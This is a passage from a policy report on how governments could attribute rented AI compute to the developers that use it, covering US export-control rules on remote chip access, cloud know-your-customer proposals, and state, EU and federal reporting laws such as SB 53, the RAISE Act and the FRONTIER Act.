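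The checks would be harder to apply to inference than to training. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that training usually involves a few large customers running long jobs, while inference involves huge numbers of small, often automated requests. It also reports an argument that capable open-weight models make control through the cloud partly obsolete, because anyone can download them and run them on hardware outside the big providers. But whoever trained such a model needed a large cluster, so the argument is stronger against monitoring how people use AI than against monitoring who trains it.

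## Laws that require cloud providers to identify customers

The United States has pursued know-your-customer checks for cloud providers mainly to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are not allowed to buy. Most of its rules and bills therefore concern foreign customers, although the two developers that rent the most compute, OpenAI and Anthropic, are American. A practical test of each measure is whether the government would learn from it that Anthropic is training models at Amazon's Indiana campus.

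### Why the rules concern foreign customers

US export controls apply when a company ships a chip out of the United States, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user or use within a foreign country. Renting out a chip does not move it or change its owner. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that its regulations did not cover computing capacity supplied through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014 (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A developer in Shanghai could therefore rent a restricted Nvidia chip in Jakarta or Virginia that it could not buy.

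The think tank IAPS, in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, cites reports that Chinese companies could access 670,000 H100e through the cloud in 2026, which would raise China's total compute by about 60%. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese companies owned about a million H100e at the end of 2025. The figure for rented compute is less certain than the one for owned compute.

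Export-control law and the emergency economic powers that presidents have used alongside it deal with foreign threats, so the Commerce Department cannot use them to make cloud providers report on U.S. customers. It would need another legal basis, such as a new statute or the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used for a separate 2024 proposal about AI models and computing clusters.

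### Chinese developers that rent abroad

Press reports describe several deals in which a Chinese developer gained the use of restricted chips in a third country. The table lists three.

| Developer | Owner and operator of the chips | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Shanghai | Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company | About 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta |
| Tencent, Shenzhen | Datasection, a Japanese data company | Most of about 15,000 Blackwell chips, in Osaka |
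| ByteDance, Beijing | Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian cloud company | About 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia (planned) |

The Wall Street Journal traced the INF Tech chips in November 2025. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, a server company in California, which sold 32 finished racks to Indosat for about $100 million. Indosat had already found a customer for the racks: INF Tech, which develops AI for finance and healthcare. The racks provide roughly 5,800 H100 equivalents. Nvidia's invoice would name Aivres, and a list of chip owners would name Indosat, but neither would name INF Tech.

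The Financial Times reported the Tencent deal a month later. Tencent accessed Datasection's chips through an intermediary, which was Datasection's direct customer. The ByteDance case, which the Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026, is the largest of the three, but the report described a planned cluster rather than a running one.

None of these deals clearly broke US law at the time, because the law followed the chip and its owner.

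### US measures since 2024

| Measure | Who checks whom | What the government receives | Status | Would it reveal Anthropic in Indiana? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule (January 2024) | US clouds and their foreign resellers check foreign customers | Reports of large training runs by foreign customers | Proposed, not made final | No |
| BIS guidance (May 2025) | Exporters and clouds look for Chinese military uses | Licence applications | Replaced in part by the 2026 rule | No |
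| Remote Access Security Act | Depends on later rules | Probably licence applications | Passed the House | No |
| Cloud Security Act (June 2026) | No required checks | Voluntary reports of suspected misuse | Introduced | No |
| BIS interim final rule (November 2026) | Exporters and foreign data centres check for Chinese customers | Licence applications and some shipment reports | In force | No |
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Cluster operators check every large customer | Records on request | Vetoed | Probably, if the state asked |

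The 2024 proposal came closest to creating the records needed to attribute rented compute to developers. It would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer and of the people who ultimately owned that customer. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and make their foreign resellers do the same. If a foreign customer used the service to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks, the provider would have had 15 days to report it, including the estimated number of operations and the expected start and end dates of the training run.

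The rule would have required providers to find out whether each customer was foreign. Amazon would have established that Anthropic was an American company and reported nothing. If providers had also had to file the same form for domestic customers, the government would have learned Anthropic's name, its cloud provider and the size of its training run.

The proposed rule was based on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, on identifying customers, in January 2021. In October 2023, President Biden signed the second, which added the duty to report training. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025. A year later, the Commerce Department had not finalized the rule.

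In May 2025 BIS tried to cover some rentals by interpreting its existing rules. It warned that companies might need a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew that the provider would use the chips to train models for Chinese parties, and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also gave exporters a list of warning signs, such as a buyer whose headquarters they could not confirm. The guidance did not require regular reports, and it did not cover an ordinary commercial developer like INF Tech unless the supplier knew of a military purpose.

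### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over the rental itself. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026). The text, in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as access by "a foreign person", over a network, to a controlled item in a different location. BIS could regulate this access if the Secretary of Commerce found that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

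This definition would cover chips inside the United States as well as abroad, so a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia could need a licence. It also covers negligent access, though the bill does not lower the standard of intent for criminal liability. Providers would therefore have a strong reason to check who their customers are. But the House text does not list the details to collect, set a compute threshold or provide a reporting form, so these would have to come from later BIS regulations.

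CongressDocket, a legislative tracker, describes several limits in the Senate's version, S. 3519:

- It applies only to people, companies and governments from named countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- It covers only infrastructure as a service, meaning the rental of basic computing resources on which the customer installs its own software.
- Commerce would have to publish a report within a year on how to reduce compliance costs, protect privacy and speed up licence decisions.

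During the House debate, Representative Michael Baumgartner described the House bill as if it, too, applied only to people from countries of concern. But the text as passed covers any "foreign person," so BIS could in principle regulate a customer in France. Neither bill would let BIS regulate an American customer. Amazon might keep a record showing that Anthropic was American, but neither bill would give BIS a reason to ask what Anthropic was training.

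The Senate has been slow to act. *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, from the bill tracker PolicySoup, lists the House bill as before the Senate Banking Committee, and *Remote Access Security Act*, from the bill tracker WTFVote, lists the Senate bill as before the same committee. The Act is not among the three export-control bills due to join the annual defence bill. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

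### The Cloud Security Act

A cloud provider that suspects a customer of misuse may not be free to tell the government. Current law generally prohibits companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, according to the Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026). Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act on June 26, 2026. The bill would create an exception that lets providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by customers associated with US adversaries.

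Moolenaar said the bill would "require" cloud platforms to verify their users' identities, but the description in the same announcement mentions only permission to report. A provider would still decide how closely to examine a customer, and it has little commercial reason to scrutinize one that pays its bills.

The bill would not permit voluntary reports about Anthropic, which has no such association. A government that wanted clouds to share records of American tenants would still need the tenants' consent, a formal legal demand or a statute requiring the disclosure.

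### The November 2026 rule

BIS did not wait for the Senate. Its interim final rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI, following an executive order.)

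The rule regulates the chips used to provide rented compute, which avoids the question of whether renting is itself an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that a company needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply a significant amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule greatly narrows the old exemption for cloud computing but does not abolish it.

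"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100e.

That is just over four racks of GB200s. Such a cluster, running at a quarter of its peak speed, would take about ten months to perform 10²⁵ operations. The threshold therefore covers customers far smaller than a frontier developer. The INF Tech cluster is nearly eight times as large, and Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 was about 1,600 times as large.

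Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how BIS dealt with some obvious ways around the threshold. An operator must add up the compute it supplies from "linked data centers", which are sites that share work as a unified whole. The rule also applies when an existing data centre changes its customers. If Indosat had bought its racks for Indonesian banks and later rented them to INF Tech, it would have needed a licence for the rental, even though no chip had moved. The rule also covers indirect access, so using an intermediary, as in the Tencent deal, does not exempt the operator.

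A Chinese developer could still split its work among ten unconnected operators, each of which could rent it 700 H100e without needing a licence. Chips spread across separate sites would be poor for synchronized pretraining but adequate for generating answers in reinforcement learning. The developer's own software might connect the sites closely enough to make them "linked", but each operator would have trouble knowing that the others existed.

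The exemption for commercial recommender systems is a larger weakness. BIS reasons that the systems behind online shops and social media do not pose the same threat. But ByteDance runs TikTok's recommender and also trains language models, and it can do both on the same chips. To tell which it was doing, the cloud operator would have to rely on ByteDance's own description or on uncertain inferences from power use and network traffic.

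Data centres that already supplied a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The applications should give BIS its first systematic list of foreign clusters with large Chinese tenants, at least for operators that want to keep buying American chips. They would link each cluster's owner, operator, site and user, which vendor records cannot do.

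They will not do so for American clusters, since domestic sales and installations are not exports. *Remote Access Security Act*, a post on the vendor blog Introl, notes that even a Chinese-owned data centre in the United States could buy controlled chips under the export rules as they stood in early 2026. The November rule does not appear to change this, because it still applies only to an export or a transfer in a foreign country.

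One export rule does produce records about American companies. BIS now also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. It exempts shipments to companies with US headquarters if the exporter reports them. If Microsoft put 50,000 chips in Malaysia and rented them to Anthropic, the exporter's report might name Microsoft. The report would identify Anthropic only if BIS asked for the tenant as well as the recipient, and it would not show whether Anthropic was using the chips for training.

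### Cost, scope and lost business

Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act mainly argue for consistency. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." The advocacy group FDD Action, in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), likewise calls remote access a dangerous loophole. Democrats made a different argument for the bill. Gabe Amo, who led for them in the debate, said President Trump had abandoned Biden's limits on remote access without replacing them. The November rule has since partly addressed that complaint.

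Cloud companies have objected that identity checks are expensive and intrusive, and that foreign customers will switch to providers that aren't required to do them. The cost depends heavily on how much compute a customer can rent before the rules apply. The 2024 proposal would have covered every foreign account, including a student renting one small server. Under the November rule, a customer can rent about 758 H100e before the operator needs a licence. At $2 per H100e-hour, that much compute costs about $13 million a year, and few customers spend that much. Operators must still check who owns their larger customers and notice when several smaller accounts belong to the same parent company.

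The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Remote Access Security Act to make providers verify customers more closely and document individual transactions (*House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). In response to the November rule, Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with many sites consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, though this could leave some chips idle. It also calls some of BIS's statements about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment on the rule.

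Scope is the harder problem for the Act. IAPS distinguishes three kinds of cloud service that a law could cover:

| Service | What the customer rents | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Computing resources on which it installs its own software | Covered | Covered |
| Platform | A managed service for building or training models | Covered | Not covered |
| Software | A finished application, such as a chatbot | Apparently covered | Not covered |

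IAPS considers the Senate bill too narrow because a Chinese developer could train the same model on a managed platform instead of on machines it controls. IAPS recommends covering both infrastructure and platforms, but only for items on Commerce's list of controlled technology. This seems the best scope for finding developers, since it would cover training on either kind of service without including every foreign user of ordinary business software.

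If the Act covered software, it could give BIS clear authority over who may use American AI models, as well as who may rent chips. According to IAPS, the Commerce Secretary told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to release its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by shutting off access to the models, although it was not clear that existing law covered remote use. Congress could settle that question in the Act, but a rule about access to models would do little to identify who had trained them.

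The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the House bill might not affect every cloud service, because the Secretary of Commerce must first find that a use could pose a serious risk. How much this protects providers depends on the Secretary's judgment. The bill requires Commerce to inform Congress about planned regulations but not to get its approval.

The business at stake would be worth about $8–12 billion a year if Chinese companies rented 670,000 H100e at $1.30 to $2 an hour. Much of that would go to foreign operators like Indosat rather than American clouds. The operators could probably find other tenants quickly in 2026, because chips were scarce and rental prices had risen. In a weaker market they would lose more, and customers might turn to clouds that use Huawei's chips.

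A licence requirement need not end these rentals, because BIS will consider applications case by case. BIS could therefore keep the control over rentals that Egan and Heim value, which depends on knowing who the customer is. If operators refuse all Chinese customers, or if those customers move to unregulated suppliers, BIS will have less information about what Chinese developers are training.

### California's domestic design

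California's SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to check large customers, wherever they came from. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

The bill defined a computing cluster as machines connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a combined peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 50,000 H100e at 8-bit speed. Abilene, Colossus 1 and Amazon's Indiana campus would have qualified.

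The duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", which for a new model meant more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. The operator then had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid and its business purpose;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model;
- check that information again if the customer repeatedly used that much compute;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer connected, with dates and times;
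- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down the customer's training promptly.

By the end of 2025, the Indiana campus had about 70 times the capacity needed to perform 10²⁶ operations in a year at a quarter of peak speed, so Anthropic would have met the threshold there. Amazon would have had to assess whether Anthropic planned to train a frontier model at the campus, and to record that assessment along with Anthropic's identity. California may not have been able to enforce this duty for a cluster in another state.

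Under the bill, the state could have found out which developer was using an operator's compute only by requesting the operator's records, so the attorney general would have had to know which operator to ask. Those records would have contained an assessment of the customer's intentions, not a measurement of a particular training run. The customer check might not have covered Google DeepMind, because it uses its parent company's chips and is not an ordinary customer.

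Newsom objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by the risks of how people used them. This objection applies more to the bill's duties on developers than to its checks on cluster operators. Even so, SB 53, the AI safety law California adopted in 2025, dropped the operator checks and put its main duties on developers.

### The EU, the United Kingdom and China

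The EU does not impose a comparable duty on cloud providers. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to the companies that provide the models, so Microsoft does not have to report a customer that trains one in its European data centres. EU cybersecurity law requires domain-name registries to verify who registers a domain, but has no similar rule for companies that rent out AI clusters. EU energy law requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report on the energy, water and equipment at their sites. These reports could help a regulator find large clusters, but they do not identify the developers that rent the machines.

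The United Kingdom has also concentrated on the security of data centres. The government named them critical national infrastructure in 2024, and its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would require large data centres to manage cyber risks and report serious incidents. An operator could comply fully without telling the government which AI developers are its tenants.

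China's identity rules are much broader. Its law against telecom and online fraud, in force since December 2022, forbids companies from providing cloud services to customers who do not supply their real identity. The law covers domestic customers and has no compute threshold. If it applied to Anthropic's arrangement with Amazon in Indiana, it would require Amazon to know Anthropic's legal name, which Amazon already does. The law does not require providers to report how much compute a customer uses or whether the customer is training a model.

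## Reports by the developers themselves

A developer is the only company involved in all of its own training. OpenAI's five known suppliers each see only the work on their own machines, but OpenAI pays all five, schedules the jobs and knows which model each job belongs to. It can therefore work out, across all its suppliers, how many operations went into one model and how much capacity it controls.

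A developer also knows numbers that outsiders have to guess. The usual estimate for pretraining is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 comes from two operations per weight to process a token, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to work out how to change the weight. The developer can check the result against its records of chip-hours and measured speed, and the two figures should roughly agree.

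A developer's report still needs checking, because the company subject to the duty also counts the compute. A developer near a threshold could describe part of the training as research or leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. An honest developer can also make mistakes, such as missing work that a subsidiary did under a separate contract.

### Executive Order 14110 and the January 2024 survey

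The US government began collecting such reports under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. A notice in the Federal Register (2024) describes the two parts of the order's Section 4.2(a).

Under the first part, companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to, had to keep the government informed about their current and planned training, who owned and held the weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. A dual-use foundation model was a general model with at least tens of billions of weights that performed well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that seriously threatened security.

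The other part required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. A company such as Google, which trains models on its own clusters, would have had to report under both parts.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to assess whether American industry can support national defence. BIS used that power to send out a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024. BIS says the recipients were companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says compute providers answered as well. Both may be right, since Microsoft, Google and Amazon are cloud providers that also train large models.

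### The September 2024 proposal

In September 2024 BIS proposed to replace the one-time survey with regular reports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) presented the rule as an extension of its long-running surveys of defence suppliers. A US company would have had to notify BIS if it did either of two things, or planned to within six months:

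- conduct a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations;
- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a peak of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, connected at more than 300 gigabits per second.

The capacity threshold for clusters was the same as in California's SB 1047, about 50,000 H100e at 8-bit speed. But BIS did not specify the precision, and at 16-bit speed a cluster would have needed about 101,000 H100s to qualify.

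Notices would be due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. BIS would send questions after a notice, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would then have 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company that stopped these activities would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total.

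The six-month outlook would have given BIS advance notice of most large runs. But if a developer planned and started a run just after the April deadline, its notice would not be due until July, and a 90-day run would be nearly over by then.

BIS also did not state whether a developer had to add together the operations from each stage of training when applying the training threshold. The threshold applied to "any AI model training run", and the definition of a run covered both pretraining and later fine-tuning. If each stage counted as its own run, a model that used 6 × 10²⁵ operations for pretraining and 6 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning would not have needed a notice.

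### Neither half asked for the tenant

Neither section 4.2(a) nor the proposed rule required a cluster's owner to name its tenant, or a developer to name its cloud provider. At Abilene, Oracle would have reported a cluster in Texas with about a million H100e, and OpenAI would have reported a training run. The required information would not have shown BIS that the run took place on that cluster.

BIS could have asked developers who supplied their compute, because the proposed rule allowed questions beyond the four topics it required. Those four topics were all about models: training activities, model weights, test results, and other safety or security matters. Some answers would probably have revealed the supplier anyway, because a developer would have found it hard to describe the physical protection of its training without mentioning the data centre.

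It is also unclear whether a tenant "possesses" a cluster, because the Federal Register notice defines a large cluster in detail but does not define possession. If Anthropic's exclusive use of Colossus 1 counted as possession, both Anthropic and SpaceX would have had to report the site, and BIS would have learned both names.

The cluster half would also have missed compute that a developer rents in smaller pieces. If a developer rented ten separate clusters of 40,000 H100e each, none would reach the threshold, so no owner would report. Together, the clusters could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days at a quarter of peak speed.

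President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still lists the rule as a proposal. The quarterly reports never began, so BIS had only a survey from before Abilene, Colossus 1 and the Indiana campus were running. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a future administration could use the same power again.

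### The European Union's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act is the main law in force under which developers report their training compute to a government. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore expect developers to estimate the total before starting a large pretraining run. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

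The threshold applies to a model's cumulative compute, which under the guidelines includes pretraining, later training and the generation of synthetic data for the model. Developers can calculate the total from their hardware use or from the size of the model and its data, and the estimate should be accurate to within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith for a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁵.

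Rented compute counts in full because the Act measures the compute that went into the model, regardless of who owned the chips. The technical documentation that developers must keep for the Commission includes the number of operations and the training time, but need not name cloud providers. The Commission can therefore learn how much compute a model took without learning where the developer trained it. It also gets no regular figure for the developer's total capacity.

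### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data. In the earlier example of a model split among three providers, the Commission's method gives 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. If synthetic data does not count under California's law, its list gives 1.0 × 10²⁶, exactly at the threshold.

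According to the National Law Review, the heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue including their affiliates. They must publish a safety framework and give California summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. These duties apply whether the developer owns or rents its chips. Developers don't have to state the amount of compute or name a supplier in any of these documents, so California learns at most that a developer considers itself above the threshold.

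New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version of the bill that the New York State Senate published in March 2025 defined a large developer as one whose compute costs exceeded $5 million for at least one frontier model and $100 million for all its frontier models together. A developer would have had to add up its bills from every cloud to apply that test. The final law instead follows California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue. It adds a disclosure statement about who owns the developer, but does not require the developer to list its suppliers.

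### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would go further by creating a national register of large frontier developers. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that one cosponsor wanted a committee to take it up in September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the FRONTIER Act will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends.

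The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ operations, and counts the same stages of training. It then sets two higher tiers by revenue and by spending on AI development over the previous 36 months:

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents |
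| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register; publish a safety framework; hire an auditor each year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organization for continuing assessment |

A large developer would have to register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. It would file a statement giving its names and addresses, its main owners and three contacts, and renew it every year. A new office in the Commerce Department would publish the register without the contact details. The register would identify the largest frontier developers, but not their compute, data centres or suppliers.

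The assessors of very large developers could learn more. They would have access to any records reasonably necessary for their work, without redactions, and would report to the government at least every six months. They would judge how well the developer controls catastrophic risks. Cloud invoices might be relevant, but the proposed legislation does not require assessors to measure compute.

The table compares how these measures treat rented compute.

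| Measure | Trigger | Does rented compute count? | Must the report name the supplier or tenant? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposed rule: training | A run above 10²⁶ operations | Yes | No, but BIS could have asked | Never final |
| 2024 proposed rule: clusters | Capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second | The owner reports it; unclear for the tenant | No, but BIS could have asked | Never final |
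| EU AI Act | A model above 10²⁵ operations | Yes | No | In force |
| SB 53 | A model above 10²⁶ operations | Yes | No | In force |
| RAISE Act | A model above 10²⁶ operations | Yes | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | A model above 10²⁶ operations | Yes | No | Introduced July 2026 |

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on developers for audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. This is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. It could make it harder for a state to add a question about suppliers later.

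### Most Claude models fall below 10²⁶

The American thresholds now look too high. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high.

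The forum user backslashN points out in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that many of the models used considerably less than 10²⁶, and that an Anthropic researcher confirmed the figures include reinforcement learning. California's counting method would therefore not put them above the threshold.

A reply to that post shows how far off an outside estimate can be. Vladimir Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 650 billion weights per token and trained on 120 tokens for each of those weights. After Kaplan's disclosure, Nesov changed the guess to 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight. The formula for pretraining gives

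old estimate: 6 × (6.5 × 10¹¹) × (7.8 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁶ operations

new estimate: 6 × (4.5 × 10¹¹) × (2.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

The new estimate is about a quarter of the old one and falls below the American threshold, which the old one exceeded. Both are above the EU threshold. The new estimate is still a guess, but Anthropic could replace it with a figure from its own records.

Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because training a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations is enough to qualify. Nesov thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than that. Its company-level duties would then continue, but a Claude model below the threshold is not a "frontier model", so California does not require a report when Anthropic releases it. A new developer that trained as efficiently as Anthropic could release very capable models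 without becoming a frontier developer.

This also casts doubt on forecasts of how many models the laws will cover. JD Supra, a legal news site, cites a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If outsiders have overestimated other developers' compute as much as Anthropic's, the real numbers will be lower.

More efficient training weakens a fixed threshold further. Nesov estimates that methods Anthropic began using in 2026 make each operation about three times as effective. A model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations with the older methods would need only 10²⁶. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them, so lowering them in response to this change would take a new law.

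BackslashN worries that dangerous models may soon need less compute than international agreements could monitor. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, which could still be above 10²⁶. The disclosure matters less for identifying today's frontier developers, because a company can train a model with modest compute and still control more than a million H100e, as Anthropic probably did at the end of 2025.

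### Choosing a different trigger

A law could lower the threshold for models, or it could base the reporting requirement on characteristics of the company itself. The options differ in when they take effect and which developers they miss.

A law could cover any developer that controls more than 100,000 H100e in total, whether owned or rented. Each of the five leading developers was probably using at least six times that much at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that this threshold would have covered OpenAI from about the end of 2023 and Anthropic from some time in 2024. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, so the threshold could have covered at most about 200 companies then, and the real number would have been much lower.

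A Senate bill from the previous Congress (available on govinfo) already used a capacity trigger, defining a "covered data center" by a peak of 10²⁰ operations per second. But it counted only machines in one place, and a developer's total has to include every cloud it uses. A capacity trigger would also cover companies that only run finished models, though they could simply report that they do no training. The trigger would miss a small developer that used 3,200 H100e for a year to train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. It would need regular updates, because the world's stock of chips is growing quickly.

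**Spending.** Companies already keep accounts, so spending is easier to audit than operations. A fixed spending threshold would also need regular updates. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, less than it spent in an average week in the third quarter of 2026. The FRONTIER Act's definition of spending covers costs however a company records them, so it would treat rented and purchased chips alike.

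The bill's spending test is much less strict than its compute test. At $2 per H100e-hour and a quarter of peak speed, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $112 million, so a developer could complete nearly nine such runs before spending $1 billion. The bill also requires both revenue and spending, so a well-funded laboratory with no revenue would not have to register. And it applies the spending test only to companies that have already trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a developer could spend $10 billion on smaller models without having to register.

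**Research and development compute.** Most of a developer's R&D compute goes to experiments, which a threshold for finished models largely ignores. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that regulation should focus on this compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

Doubling R&D compute with the same labour would then speed up progress by about 37%. The exponents are uncertain, but Tadepalli notes that the main conclusion does not depend on them. A regulator could not apply this trigger using cloud bills alone, because the same chips can switch between research and serving customers. It would need the developer's own records of how it divides its chips between the two. Anthropic has begun to publish some information of this kind voluntarily in *Measurements for understanding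 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how it allocates compute.

Capability is closest to what regulators care about. The EU already uses it to supplement its compute threshold. The Commission can apply its stricter rules to a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations if other evidence, such as test results or the number of users, shows comparable abilities or impact. But a developer can't measure a model's abilities until it has at least partly trained the model, so a capability trigger gives less warning than one based on planned compute.

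OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. A trigger based on loss alone would miss gains from reinforcement learning. In a counterexample from Kaplan, reported by Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences may mean little.

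For attribution, total capacity is probably the best basis for deciding who reports, with a second threshold of about 10²⁵ operations per model to catch smaller developers. A company above either threshold would report its total capacity, its suppliers and the training compute of each large model. Anthropic would have to report even if all its new models stayed below 10²⁶. Capability tests could determine which models need stricter safety measures, but a regulator does not need them to find out who is using the chips.

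### False and missing reports

Large developers have some reason to report honestly, because employees, auditors and cloud providers could contradict them. The fines for not reporting are a weaker incentive. Under the FRONTIER Act, an unregistered large developer would face a fine of $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on compute and infrastructure about every 50 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The bill also has a general penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, but it is unclear whether that would apply on top of the registration fine. A court order to comply would probably be a stronger threat.

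A developer that never registers is a bigger problem than one that understates its total. If only developers have to report, the regulator has no other list that would show who is missing. The 2024 proposal would also have missed foreign developers operating from abroad, since it applied only to US companies and people in the United States. A Chinese developer in Shanghai that rented an American cluster would not have had to report its training. The FRONTIER Act would cover any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include that company, though a fine would be hard to collect.

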